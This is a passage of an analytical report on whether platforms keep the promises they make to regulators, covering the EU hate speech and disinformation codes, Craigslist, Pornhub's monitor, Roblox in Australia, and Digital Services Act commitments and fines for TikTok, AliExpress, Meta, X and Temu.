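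The slowdown is harder to explain away. The share of notices assessed within a day fell by 26 percentage points over two rounds, and in 2022 every large platform except TikTok was slower than the year before. Testing ended in May 2022, five months before Elon Musk bought Twitter, so his mass dismissals could not have caused its poor score, although news coverage at the time, such as an Associated Press report on PBS News, linked the two. The dismissals may have made things worse later.

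The threat of legislation may have lost its force. The Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, before both of the weaker rounds, and a company that expects a law whatever it does has less reason to do well under a voluntary code. Only the timing supports this explanation. The pandemic could also explain the weaker results, since some testers complained that it had distracted platforms from hate speech.

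Jourová called the 2022 decline "worrying" in the European Commission's *EU Code of Conduct against online hate speech* (2022). The companies had still reviewed 64.4% of notices within a day, and the code asked only for a majority, so the decline was not a breach.

### What the companies knew about the test

The Commission told the companies roughly when each round would take place, but not the exact dates. Several testers also told Michalon that a company could easily spot an unusual pattern of reports. One said that during the test period "no one takes sick leave or goes on holidays" in the relevant departments. A Commission official accepted that the companies probably knew about the tests but doubted that this changed how they handled hate speech.

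Tests outside the official rounds suggest that platforms did better during those rounds. From 2018, several groups of testers, most of them with EU funding, ran their own checks using the same basic method. One project found that most platforms removed a larger share of posts within 24 hours during official rounds than at other times. In 2021 the International Network Against Cyber Hate (INACH), which coordinates many of the testers, concluded that the companies did "mostly worse" when the Commission was not testing them. Continuous monitoring in 2023 and 2024, with between 1,700 and 7,200 cases for each platform, found that most platforms fell well short of the code. According to EU Neighbours, the Commission acknowledged in June 2020 that comparable tests at other times had given different results.

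The size of the gap between official and unofficial results is uncertain, because the unofficial tests usually covered fewer countries and results vary widely between countries. In one unofficial round, platforms assessed 98% of the posts reported from Estonia and Slovakia but 2% of those from Romania. Instagram also did better in one unofficial test than in the official one. Still, platforms mostly did better in the official tests, so the official figures probably show what the companies could do when they were paying attention.

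The testers also chose which posts to report, and the companies disputed some of their choices. In 2022 Facebook disagreed with 15.5% of the notices it received and removed 69.1% of the reported posts. If it left up every post it disputed, it also left up about 15% of the reported posts without disputing that they broke its rules or the law.

The tests also covered only posts that someone had reported, so they did not measure how much hate speech users saw. That would have needed a random sample of what users see, which the code never required.

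The Commission then held no official tests in 2023 or 2024, while it renegotiated the code with the companies. It paid INACH to run unofficial rounds instead. One tester told Michalon that the Commission had not wanted to put extra pressure on the companies. The official record therefore has no figures for the first two years after Musk took over Twitter, when an independent check would have been especially useful.

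### The disinformation code and X's departure

The EU's code on disinformation, which dates from 2018, has relied mainly on the companies' own reports. According to the European Commission, the largest platforms commit to reporting every six months on what they have done, and signatories that are not platforms report once a year. A test like the one for hate speech would be harder to design, because most disinformation is legal and the testers would first have to agree on which posts were false and harmful.

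In early 2023 the Commission criticised Twitter's report for containing too little data. Twitter left the code that May without penalty and stopped publishing reports under it.

Twitter, by then called X, nevertheless stayed in the hate speech code and signed the new version in 2025 (Kroet, 2025), probably because leaving would have gained it little. The Digital Services Act already requires platforms to deal with notices of illegal content, but it doesn't require them to remove lawful falsehoods.

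### The same promise inside the Digital Services Act

In 2025 the Commission brought both codes into the Digital Services Act, the hate speech code on 20 January and the disinformation code on 1 July. Both remain voluntary, but the largest platforms that sign must now pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they keep their commitments, and the Commission can use the codes as a benchmark when it judges whether a platform has done enough to reduce serious risks. According to the Act's preamble, the Commission may also take into account an unexplained refusal to join a code. A company that left a code today would therefore risk more than Twitter did in 2023.

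The new hate speech code has twelve signatories, seven of which are large enough to need audits. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Revised code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* says the code covers every kind of online hate speech that national law prohibits, beyond the categories in the 2008 decision. But the review target hardly changed. Signatories must review at least half of the notices from approved "monitoring reporters" within 24 hours, although the companies had averaged 90.4% in 2019. The Commission again left civil-society groups out of the negotiations, even though the Act provides for their involvement.

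The first test under the new code ran from 3 November to 12 December 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published X's assessment under code of conduct* (2026) puts the sample at 3,356 notices from 41 monitoring reporters in 24 countries. Szczepanski's *Online Hate Moderation* (2026) reports that the platforms removed 60.6% of the flagged posts. This is slightly lower than in 2022, but the Commission changed the method and says the results are not comparable with earlier rounds, so the long series ended in 2022.

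The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) reported that the platforms had kept their promise to review most notices within a day. INACH's *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026), which gives the testers' own figures, supports this for four of the five platforms that received notices. Instagram reviewed 82% of notices within a day, TikTok 77%, Facebook 72% and X 55%, while YouTube reviewed 20%.

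Part of the disagreement over YouTube may come from how INACH counted. Its testers saw no sign of assessment for 74% of their notices to YouTube, but YouTube may have reviewed some of those posts without telling anyone. In 2022 YouTube replied to only 13.5% of notices, yet the Commission recorded that it had assessed 83.3% within a day. The companies other than X also disputed many of the 2025 notices or classed them as errors, often because the reporter had apparently used the wrong channel. But missing replies can't explain YouTube's lower removal rate. It took down only 27% of the posts that INACH's testers reported as ordinary users, compared with 90.4% of all reported posts in 2022, a large difference even allowing for the change of method.

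INACH thought the platforms had done considerably better than in 2024, when it ran the test itself. That could be real progress, or the old pattern of platforms behaving better during official rounds. Its testers also found that X often blocked a post in one country but left it visible elsewhere, and that the platforms removed nothing in Maltese.

Figures from other sources are also hard to reconcile. TikTok reported that within 24 hours it reviewed 88.7% of the content users flagged, according to Social Media Today, but that figure covers far more than hate speech. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms, examined 1,400 decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech. It overturned 70% of those decisions in the year to March 2026, Euronews (2026) reported. People tend to appeal only when they feel strongly that the platform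 was wrong, so the error rate across all decisions is probably much lower.

The new audits won't settle the matter, because they measure companies against the risks listed in the Act. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) points out that the 2026 reports do not address whether users are safe. The Commission does not appear to have penalised any company for missing the hate speech code's target, before or after the code became part of the Act.

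## Craigslist, Pornhub and Roblox: promises on sexual exploitation

Outsiders find it much harder to check how platforms handle sexual exploitation than how they handle hate speech. Testers of the EU hate speech code could find an illegal post, report it and see what happened. But grooming happens in private conversations, often only the victim knows that a video is non-consensual, and nobody may lawfully upload images of child abuse to find out whether a site blocks them. It therefore matters a great deal who does the checking and how much they can see.

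Craigslist, a US classified ads site, mostly policed itself after it made promises to state attorneys general in 2008. US prosecutors required the owner of the video site Pornhub to accept an outside monitor. Australia's online safety regulator ran its own tests of the gaming platform Roblox after the company reported that it had kept its promises.

### Craigslist: a phone number and a credit card

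Craigslist had an "erotic services" section where escorts could advertise. In November 2008, CBS News reported that police across the United States were arresting people who used sites like Craigslist to sell women and children for sex. On 6 November, 43 state attorneys general and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US non-profit, announced an agreement with the company. Advertisers in the section would have to give a working phone number and pay a fee with a valid credit card, according to the Arizona Attorney General's *Terry Goddard Announces Multi-State Agreement with Craigslist* (2008). The Washington State Attorney General said Craigslist would give those details to police who had a subpoena and donate the fees to charity.

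The fee was usually $5, too small to deter anyone by itself. The phone number and card were supposed to deter advertisers by making them traceable. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut attorney general who led the negotiations, hoped that prostitutes would stop using the site once they knew a post could lead to their arrest, according to MediaPost's *Craigslist, AGs Aim To Curb Prostitution Ads*. Craigslist also said it had sued 14 companies that sold ways around its defences, including its phone checks, so evading those checks was evidently already a business when Craigslist promised to rely on them.

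Craigslist's chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, said the deal would let legitimate escort services keep advertising. He saw it as a way of "raising the accountability", not as a penalty, according to HeraldNet's *Craigslist to target ads for prostitution*.

By May 2009 Craigslist said it had built the promised phone and card checks and a system for users to flag objectionable listings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *States want erotic ads off Craigslist*. But the attorneys general were no longer satisfied. In Internet News' *Craigslist Facing Ultimatum Over Sex Ads*, Blumenthal called the measures "so far inadequate". Channel Insider's *Craigslist Pressured by States to Curb Erotic Ads* reported that Lisa Madigan, the Illinois attorney general, called the section "nothing more than an Internet brothel" and wanted it closed.

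The killing of a woman who advertised massage on Craigslist had raised the pressure more than any new count of advertisements. Prosecutors had charged a Boston medical student with her murder. The agreement could hardly have prevented the killing, because it provided for identifying people who posted advertisements, and the suspect was accused of answering one.

From the start, the attorneys general had also wanted the advertisements for prostitution to disappear, but Craigslist had agreed to make advertisers traceable. It could keep that promise in full while the advertisements continued. The attorneys general also had limited means of compelling Craigslist to remove them. Jerry Brown, California's attorney general, whose state had not joined the agreement, told the Los Angeles Times that the law gave internet companies "a lot of protection". The sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, had sued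 Craigslist that March, but the attorneys general relied mainly on publicity.

Publicity soon led Craigslist to change its policy. On 12 May 2009, just over six months after the agreement, it stopped accepting erotic services listings and let the existing ones expire within seven days, according to the Illinois announcement reprinted by Windy City Times (2009). It opened an "adult services" section, where staff would check every advertisement by hand, and banned nude or graphic photographs there. Manual review catches explicit wording and pictures, but a reviewer can't tell from an advertisement whether the person in it is being forced to work, or reliably tell her age.

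### Where the advertisements went

Craigslist closed its adult section in the United States in 2010. Backpage, a rival classifieds site, then became the best-known American site for adult advertisements, until federal authorities seized it in 2018. Advertisers appear to have moved from Craigslist to Backpage, but it's unclear how much of Backpage's business came from Craigslist, because Backpage might have grown anyway.

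A fall in listings on Craigslist itself would be just as hard to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that new advertisements in the erotic section fell from 1,000 a day to 200 after the phone and card checks began, but 600 of the missing 800 reappeared on other sites or under massage in a free section of Craigslist. Craigslist could truthfully have announced an 80% fall in the erotic section, although the total number of new advertisements had fallen by only 20%.

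Researchers could have run a better test with the phone numbers that Craigslist collected. They could have taken the numbers from its last week of adult advertisements and counted how many appeared on rival sites a month later. The count would have understated how many sellers had moved, because some would have changed their numbers.

Displacement can also make policing worse. Craigslist had promised to answer subpoenas and held verified phone numbers and card details. If advertisers move to a site that keeps no records or operates from another country, the police lose that evidence, even if the number of advertisements falls. An agreement with one company should therefore be judged partly by how well its rivals, which the agreement does not bind, cooperate with the police.

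### Pornhub's owner under a criminal charge

The attorneys general had no charge pending against Craigslist, but federal prosecutors in New York had one against Aylo, which owns Pornhub and was formerly called MindGeek. *Company behind Pornhub says it has reached deferred prosecution agreement in U.S* (Patriquin, 2023) reported that the charge concerned Aylo's relationship with a sex-trafficking website. On 21 December 2023 Aylo appeared in court in Brooklyn on a charge of unlawful monetary transactions involving the proceeds of sex trafficking, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Pornhub Parent Company Admits to Receiving Proceeds of Sex Trafficking*.

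Prosecutors agreed to defer the case against Aylo, Pornhub's owner, for three years. They said Aylo had enriched itself by "turning a blind eye" to victims who had complained to it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Feds give Pornhub deferred prosecution agreement in criminal sex trafficking case*. Aylo agreed to pay US$1.8 million and to compensate women whose videos had appeared on its sites without their consent, according to The Star's *Pornhub owner agrees to pay US$1.8mil and independent monitor* (2023). The US$1.8 million, which doesn't include that compensation, is less than the A$7.5 million that the Commonwealth Bank paid in Australia over unwanted marketing messages.

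Aylo admitted the conduct, unlike the companies that gave undertakings to the CMA. In the agreement, published by the U.S. Department of Justice, the company accepts that the prosecutors' statement of facts is true and agrees that they may use it at any trial. This gives the prosecutors far more leverage than the CMA had over Facebook.

The agreement also required an independent monitor. The office of the US deputy attorney general had to approve the choice, and Aylo may not employ the monitor for two years after the agreement ends, according to Techdirt's *Aylo's Deferred Prosecution Agreement Will Make Pornhub a Much Safer Platform* (2023). The employment ban matters because a law firm that hopes for later work from a company has a reason to go easy on it. The paid assessors who reported on Facebook and Twitter under their US privacy orders had much the same incentive.

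The monitor is a Toronto law firm, Henein Hutchinson Robitaille. It reviews how Aylo responds to takedown requests and screens for illegal material, including child sexual abuse, according to Business Insider's *A DOJ-approved monitor begins policing how Pornhub screens for illegal videos* (2024). Monitors under such agreements can normally ask for any relevant document, visit offices and interview staff, though a company can usually withhold its lawyers' confidential advice. A monitor with that access could check the complaints Aylo received against the dates it removed the videos, or read moderators' notes on a video they approved by mistake.

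Outsiders can test only part of this. A performer could upload a video of herself, report it as non-consensual through the public form and time the response. This would show whether takedowns work for somebody who knows the video exists, but not how well the company screens uploads for abuse. The only lawful way to check the screening is to examine the company's own records, so an inside checker is close to indispensable.

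### What the public has learned, and the end of the term

US prosecutors usually keep monitors' reports confidential, and no report on Aylo appears to be public. Aylo has kept its first promise, to accept a monitor, though the monitor started nearly eight months after the court hearing. The monitor and the prosecutors may be able to tell whether the company removes more illegal videos than before, whether fewer remain and whether any improvement will last, but the public cannot. Techdirt predicted that the agreement would make Pornhub much safer, but three years later no one has published a figure that could test the prediction.

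The argument for keeping Amazon's thresholds secret also applies here, and staff may speak more freely to a monitor who won't publish their words. But neither reason applies to a yearly count of how many takedown requests Aylo received and how long the slowest tenth of them took.

Published accounts conflict on when the monitoring ends. Techdirt says Aylo must keep the monitor for three years from the signing of the agreement, until about 21 December 2026. Business Insider reported that a three-year monitorship began on 9 August 2024, which would take it to August 2027. If Techdirt's date is right, the monitor will have about 28 months at the company instead of 36.

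If Aylo has complied when the agreement expires, the prosecutors will drop the charge. They will then lose their strongest threat, because punishing a later lapse would require a new case. Aylo will therefore have much less reason to comply after that.

Aylo's 2025 settlement with the FTC and the state of Utah may cover part of the gap. They had alleged that Aylo misled users about its efforts to keep child sexual abuse material and non-consensual videos off its sites. The resulting order is backed by financial penalties, which are a weaker threat than a criminal trial on facts that the company has already admitted. Regulators often settle over conduct that is years old, as the FTC did with Sunday Riley, so the case doesn't show that the monitor failed.

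### Roblox: the company reports that it has finished

Roblox users build games and play each other's. About 1.7 million Australian children use the platform, and Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner (eSafety), worried that adults were using it to groom children. An offender can first contact a child on a game site, then move the conversation to an encrypted messaging service, according to eSafety's *Log 207 Document Set* (2026), which includes its briefings for a Senate hearing.

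In September 2025, after months of talks, Roblox made nine commitments to the regulator, due by the end of the year. eSafety's *Roblox commits to lift game to protect kids from online grooming* describes the main ones. Roblox would switch off chat for Australian children until software had estimated their age from their face, and would then stop under-16s from chatting with adults. It would also make under-16s' accounts private by default and introduce tools to prevent adults from contacting them without a parent's consent.

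No court order backed these promises, although a binding industry standard already required similar protections. Age checks for chat began in Australia on 3 December, and at the end of the year Roblox told eSafety that it had kept all its promises. In a January briefing published in eSafety's *LOG 187 Document Set* (2026), the regulator listed the promises among the outcomes of its compliance work but said it was still monitoring them.

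Reports of exploitation continued. In early February 2026 eSafety told Roblox that it would test the commitments directly (eSafety, *Roblox on notice over ongoing concerns about online child grooming*). Anika Wells, the communications minister, wrote to the company that problems "appear to persist" (Information Age, *Australia puts Roblox on notice over child safety concerns*), and then met its chief executive in Brisbane. By April, according to the Australian Government, Roblox had promised further changes worldwide, and by June it had launched separate account types for under-16s.

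### What the regulator found

eSafety announced the results on 20 August 2026, together with a new agreement that a court can enforce. The table sets the promises of 2025 beside the faults that eSafety published and the terms that Roblox then accepted.

| Subject | Promise, September 2025 | Test, 2026 | Undertaking, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Off until an age check, then no chat between adults and under-16s | No fault published | Not mentioned in the announcement |
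| Other contact | Tools to prevent adults from contacting under-16s without parental consent | Adults could send connection requests to young children, and both could reply to each other's forum posts, without parental consent | Prevent adults from contacting unknown children without parental consent |
| Privacy | Under-16s' accounts private by default | Anyone on Roblox could see children's profiles and connections | Children's accounts private by default |
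| Complaints | Not among the published promises | No fault published | Accessible reporting that tells users the outcome |
| Outside audit | None | Not applicable | Independent auditor to assess the safety measures |

A Roblox spokesperson told EducationHQ that the company had kept its commitments and that eSafety's investigation had found no issues related to them. Roblox also believes it was meeting its legal obligations.

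The evidence supports Roblox on chat, which was the largest change and the one where eSafety published no finding of fault. Roblox may also be relying on the wording of its promise about contact, since a company can introduce "tools to prevent" something without preventing it. But as eSafety explains in its guide to Roblox, users send connection requests to join each other's lists of contacts, which can hold up to 1,000 people and let them stay in touch. An adult who sends a child a connection request has contacted that child in any ordinary sense.

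Roblox's position on privacy is even weaker. eSafety found that children could not restrict who saw their profiles, which included their interests and the names of their connections. Such accounts hardly seem private by default. In its August undertaking, Roblox repeated the promise due at the end of 2025 almost word for word, with a new deadline nearly eleven months after the old one. Wells said that Roblox had "talked a big game" (Rintoul, *Anika Wells puts Roblox on notice over child safety*).

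The test was in one respect stronger evidence than the official hate speech tests, because eSafety still found ways to reach children even though Roblox had known since February that checks were coming. Any special effort Roblox made should have improved the result. The test is otherwise hard to assess, because eSafety's announcement did not give the test dates or the number of accounts involved. Some of the faults may date from before Roblox launched its new accounts for children, though eSafety presumably would not have required fixes in August for problems that no longer existed.

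### The second promise and its auditor

The new undertaking lasts three years (Sinha, 2026, *Roblox provides undertaking to strengthen child safety in Australia*). Roblox had three months to make the changes. It must also hire an independent auditor, the first that eSafety has required, to judge whether the measures work. "Roblox cannot mark their own homework," said the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant (The Straits Times, 2026, *Australia secures court-enforceable child safety undertaking from Roblox*). But Roblox will hire the auditor, whereas the European Commission's settlement with AliExpress created a monitoring trustee who reports to the regulator.

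One of the auditor's jobs is to check the age estimates that Roblox's chat limits depend on. Roblox told Britain's Ofcom that the software was wrong by an average of 1.4 years for users under 18. That average is respectable, but it includes no adults, so it doesn't show how often the software mistakes an adult for a child. This is the dangerous error, because the adult can then chat with children. A useful audit would report how often the software places people aged 18 to 25 below 16, and how often an adult passes by using somebody else's face.

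If Roblox breaks the undertaking, eSafety can ask the Federal Court to order it to comply. The penalty of up to A$49.5 million applies to breaches of the codes and standards, so eSafety would probably still have to prove such a breach, which Roblox contests. eSafety has had trouble collecting even small fines from companies that resist. In April 2026 it was still in court over a A$610,500 fine that X had left unpaid since 2023, and Telegram had not paid a fine of A$957,780. An agreed audit may well have been more useful to eSafety than another disputed fine.

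In early October eSafety reported on four game companies. The Queenslander's *Online gaming giants told to lift safety standards* (2026) said Roblox had already made some changes under the undertaking, but Inman Grant said, "We'll have to see what they actually deliver in the coming months". The deadline passed around 20 November, and eSafety does not appear to have announced whether Roblox met it.

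### What a test of features leaves out

eSafety's test was good at showing whether an adult can reach a child on Roblox. It could not show how often adults do. Suppose, to invent a rate, that strangers approach one child in a thousand each month. This would be 1,700 Australian children, yet ten dummy accounts left open for a month would attract nobody about 99% of the time (0.999^10 ≈ 0.99). The company could count approaches from its own records, since it says it doesn't encrypt chat and monitors it. None of the published terms requires it to release such a count.

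The regulator also has to watch other services. The makers of OmeTV, an app that connected strangers by video, withdrew it from Australia after receiving a formal warning in August 2025 over failures that included letting adults contact children, but its users could move to similar apps. The social media ban for under-16s, which took effect that December, exempts games and so may push children towards Roblox. Tama Leaver, an internet researcher at Curtin University, warned of this before the ban began, according to Rintoul. In eSafety's survey of parents, the share whose children aged 8 to 15 had a social media account fell from 49.7% to 31.3% after the ban. If many of those children now spend the time on Roblox, adults could approach more children there even as the company's protections improve.

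## EU binding commitments: TikTok, AliExpress and Meta

Roblox's first promises to eSafety were not backed by a court order, but in the EU, Article 71 of the Digital Services Act lets the European Commission make a very large platform's promises legally binding immediately. By December 2026 it had done this twice with TikTok and once each with AliExpress and Meta. Three of the four decisions are less than eighteen months old, so it is easier to judge how well the Commission and the companies drafted the promises than whether the companies will keep them.

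### How a case ends in binding commitments

A case usually goes through these steps:

1. The Commission asks the platform for information about something that worries it.
2. It opens formal proceedings and lists the duties it suspects the platform of breaking.
3. It investigates, and may send the company preliminary findings. These explain the Commission's case so that the company can answer it, and they are not a ruling.
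4. The company offers commitments, which it can do at any time while the proceedings are open.
5. The Commission either makes the commitments binding and closes the case, or rejects them with reasons.

The Commission can't impose commitments that a company has not offered. If it accepts an offer, it can reopen the case if the facts change materially, the company breaks its commitments, or the company gave it incomplete, incorrect or misleading information (Article 71, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*). The last ground is useful because a platform knows far more than the Commission about its own systems when they negotiate.

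Article 73, which covers formal findings of a breach, lists a broken commitment as a separate ground, so the Commission can punish one without proving the original violation (text on Prighter). To fine Meta for making illegal content too hard to report, the Commission would have had to establish what counts as too hard, and Meta could have disputed that in court for years. Now that Meta has promised a reporting tool within two clicks, the Commission only has to check whether users can reach it in two clicks.

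Commitments don't shorten the procedure, because the Commission must still send the company preliminary findings before it rules that the company has broken a commitment. They also help much less if the wording is vague, because a company that promises "robust" checks can argue about what "robust" means, just as it could have argued about the original law.

### What the companies promised

The time from opening a case to binding commitments has varied from about three and a half months to 31 months.

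| Decision | Case opened | Commitments binding | Time between | A promise that outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite rewards | 22 April 2024 | 5 August 2024 | 3½ months | No rewards programme in the EU |
| AliExpress | 14 March 2024 | 18 June 2025 | 15 months | A labelled button for reporting listings, even without an account |
| TikTok advertising library | 19 February 2024 | December 2025 | Over 21 months | Improvements to the library within 2 to 12 months |
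| Meta reporting tools | 30 April 2024 | 30 November 2026 | 31 months | Reporting tool within two clicks |

TikTok Lite, a separate TikTok app, had a programme that rewarded people for using the app. The European Commission was worried that the design might be addictive and that TikTok had not assessed the risks, particularly to children's mental health (Chapman, *Lessons From AliExpress’ Binding Commitments Under EU's Digital Services Act*, 2025). According to the Commission, TikTok promised to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get around the withdrawal.

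Nobody appears to have reported the programme's return. That is fairly good evidence that it has not returned, because a rewards programme only works if users know about it, and journalists and rival companies would soon notice one. TikTok's promise not to get around the withdrawal is harder to apply. If TikTok gave users badges for opening the app every day, for example, the Commission would have to decide whether the badges amounted to a rewards programme.

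### AliExpress and its monitoring trustee

AliExpress made many more promises, and an ordinary shopper could check several of them in a few minutes. The site must label advertisements, show seller information on each product page and include an appeal link in every moderation decision.

Other promises are hard to check without inside access. AliExpress agreed to strengthen its penalties for sellers who use "hidden links", which are fake listings for illegal and usually counterfeit goods. A listing might show a phone case, while buyers who came from a link elsewhere know they will receive a fake designer bag. AliExpress also promised "robust" screening of the partners who promote its products and stricter checks on food supplement sellers. It must bring in outside specialists to help find hidden links and to search the site for medicines.

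The monitoring trustee is the main independent check on AliExpress's commitments. Its first report was due in November 2025, and a report on the first year should have followed in 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published either report or announced whether AliExpress is complying.

The division of work between the trustee and the company is also odd. According to the European Commission, the trustee reports on whether AliExpress has carried out its commitments, while AliExpress's own team assesses both whether it has done so and whether the commitments are effective. The Commission says it will monitor effectiveness too, but it may have to rely heavily on the company's figures. A trustee who bought products through suspected hidden links every few months would better show whether the counterfeit trade had shrunk.

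### TikTok's advertising library

Very large platforms must keep a public, searchable library of the advertisements they show. Researchers and regulators use these libraries to find scams, advertisements for illegal products and covert election campaigns. Which? used the libraries of Meta, Google and TikTok to find firms that the FCA had warned about. An incomplete library can therefore hide evidence that a platform has broken other promises.

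TikTok has between two and twelve months to carry out its commitments to improve its ad library, depending on the commitment, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*. The last deadline therefore falls in December 2026. The Commission does not appear to have reported whether TikTok met the earlier ones.

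Staggered deadlines are sensible because they stop TikTok from using the hardest change as an excuse to delay the easy ones, and they give the Commission an early indication of how seriously the company is working. But the public benefits from that indication only if someone announces the results. An outside group could also test the ad library by asking a few hundred volunteers to record the ads in their feeds and then searching it for each one.

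### Meta's two clicks

The Commission's case against Meta covered both reporting illegal content and appealing against moderation decisions. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026) lists what Meta promised for Facebook and Instagram:

- People will reach the tool for reporting illegal content within two clicks, instead of 11 to 20.
- The form will fill in what Meta already knows, such as a signed-in user's name and the post's address.
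- Users will choose from common categories, such as fraud or illegal goods, and will not have to give a legal explanation.
- Meta will separate reports of illegal content from reports of posts that break its own rules.
- It will remove manipulative wording, such as prompts to consult a lawyer before reporting.
- People who appeal will get a text box for their reasons and can attach up to three files.

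These terms are the most precise in the four decisions, and they include a published baseline, which Amazon's undertaking lacked. Meta has until about 30 March 2027 to make the changes, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. After that, anyone in the EU with an account will be able to check most of them.

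If one person in twenty gave up at each click (an invented rate), 57% would get through 11 clicks (0.95^11 ≈ 0.57), 36% through 20 and 90% through two. At that rate, cutting the process from 11–20 clicks to two would bring Meta 1.6 to 2.5 times as many reports.

More reports would reduce harm only if Meta dealt with them properly. None of the published terms sets a time limit for reviewing a report or requires Meta to hire more reviewers, so a large increase in reports could slow its reviews. The hate speech code sets a target for review times, but it is voluntary and covers only hate speech. Meta could therefore keep all its new commitments while illegal posts stayed up as long as before.

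The German journalist Anna Ströbele Romero also thinks the improvements are superficial, as suggested by her title, *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (2026). She points out that they leave other problems unsolved, including accounts that Meta suspends without justification. The commitments also omit researchers' access to public data, which the Commission had raised along with the reporting tools in its announcement *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025).

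### Why AliExpress was fined anyway

PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act* reports that on 18 June 2025 the Commission both accepted AliExpress's commitments and preliminarily found that the company was doing too little about illegal products. On 20 July 2026, the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million, the largest fine so far under the Act.

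The Commission fined AliExpress for poor risk assessment and weak measures against illegal products, not for breaking its commitments. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, the Commission found that AliExpress had overestimated how well its detection system worked and underestimated its moderators' workload. It had not properly measured whether banned products reappeared in similar forms. Sellers could avoid its product checks by listing goods in the wrong category, and shops that sold illegal products stayed open because AliExpress enforced its penalties poorly.

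AliExpress called the fine disproportionate, saying the amount "does not adequately reflect our established framework" or the improvements it had made (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*). According to Lewis Silkin, the company also pointed to its voluntary commitments and reportedly plans to appeal.

The company has some grounds to complain that it was fined over a problem it had already agreed to fix. Its commitments included tougher penalties for some dishonest sellers, and the Commission fined it partly for failing to enforce penalties against sellers.

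But the Commission has the better argument. The commitments covered specific risks, such as hidden links and medicines, while the fine concerned how AliExpress handled illegal products across the whole site. The breaches ran until at least June 2025, when the commitments began, so the fine was mainly or entirely for conduct before then. AliExpress also knew from the start that it had settled only part of the case.

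The stronger objection is that if partial commitments earn no discount on the rest of a case, the next company may hold them back until it can settle everything at once. Lewis Silkin reports that the Commission took the Act's novelty into account when it set the fine, but does not mention any reduction for the commitments. Britain's CMA, by contrast, offers a discount of up to 40% to companies that admit a breach and settle. A platform would still have some reason to offer partial commitments early, since it avoids a fine on whatever it settles.

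### The other route: a fine, then an action plan

A company fined for breaking the duties that apply only to the largest platforms must draw up an action plan. Under Article 75, as published on Prighter, the plan must include an independent audit and name the auditors, their methods and the timing. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, has a month to give its opinion, and the Commission then has another month to decide whether the plan is good enough.

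X was the first of the companies discussed here to go through this process. The Commission fined it €120 million in December 2025 and accepted its plan on 16 July 2026. X promised a better search tool for its advertising library, free access to public data for eligible researchers, and faster decisions on their applications. It must also stop using its terms of service to bar those researchers from automatically collecting public data.

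The Board thought X's plan was inadequate, mainly because of the audit. The Commission accepted the plan anyway after clarifying several points (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has six months, until mid-January 2027, to make the changes. It must then submit an audit and carry out everything the auditor recommends. That last requirement is stronger than the one Amazon accepted, under which Amazon can refuse a CMA recommendation and wait for the CMA to go to court.

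In May 2026 the Commission fined Temu, another Chinese-owned marketplace, €200 million for a poor risk assessment. It had relied on general information about online shopping, although tests of products on Temu's own site showed that many chargers failed basic safety checks (EconoTimes, *EU Gives Temu Four Months to Carry Out Digital Services Act Plan*, 2026). The Commission accepted Temu's plan on 26 October. Temu must now use "reliable metrics" to show whether its measures reduce the risk from illegal products (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*, 2026).

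Temu's promise comes closer to measuring outcomes than any of the commitments do, although Temu will choose and calculate the metrics itself. Regulators could check independently whether the share of dangerous products had fallen by buying the same kinds of chargers and toys again in a year and repeating the product tests.

Three weeks after accepting Temu's plan, the Commission preliminarily found that the company's product checks, moderation and penalties for sellers were ineffective (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The earlier fine was for failing to assess the risks properly, while the new finding is about failing to reduce them. A company can therefore promise a better assessment while the products on its platform remain unsafe.

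AliExpress had to submit its own plan by 20 October 2026, so the Commission's decision should come around 20 December.

### Which route works better?

TikTok and X both had to improve their advertising libraries, and the Commission decided both cases in December 2025. TikTok offered commitments and paid no fine, while X was fined and its plan took another seven months to agree. Even so, they should finish about a month apart, since TikTok's last deadline is in December 2026 and X's is in January 2027. But TikTok had to make some of its changes much sooner, and X has to pay for an audit as well as the fine.

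The comparison weakens the usual argument that commitments get results much faster, though it isn't perfect, since X's fine also covered other matters and its case may have been more serious. Meta's commitments took 31 months, while the Commission opened its case against Temu, fined it and approved its plan in about 24 months. The best evidence that commitments are faster comes from AliExpress, where the issues the company settled became binding duties 18 months before the Commission is due to decide on a plan for the rest. Even there, the Commission and the company may have settled the easier issues first.

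The fine also leads to a stronger check, because Article 75 requires an independent audit of every action plan, while Article 71 requires no outside check on commitments. AliExpress has a trustee because the parties agreed on one. The Commission announced no trustee for Meta and said only that it would monitor compliance carefully. The largest platforms already undergo yearly audits of their duties under the Act, but those audits cover much more than the commitments and may not examine each one closely.

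This gap matters because some of the terms are loose. AliExpress promised a "user-friendly option" for changing its recommendations, which Chapman pointed out is not an objective and measurable goal. It also promised researchers access to public data for studying "systemic risks" without defining either term, so it could interpret both narrowly and turn researchers away. Chapman wanted measurable benchmarks and outside verification, but acknowledged that the Commission might hold more detailed, unpublished terms.

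Jahangir's *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (2026), which Tech Policy Press published after Chapman's analysis, reports that the Commission similarly found the commitments short on measurable targets and outside verification. The Commission's brief announcement of the fine, *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), does not mention this. Chapman's criticism is sound whether or not the Commission shares it.

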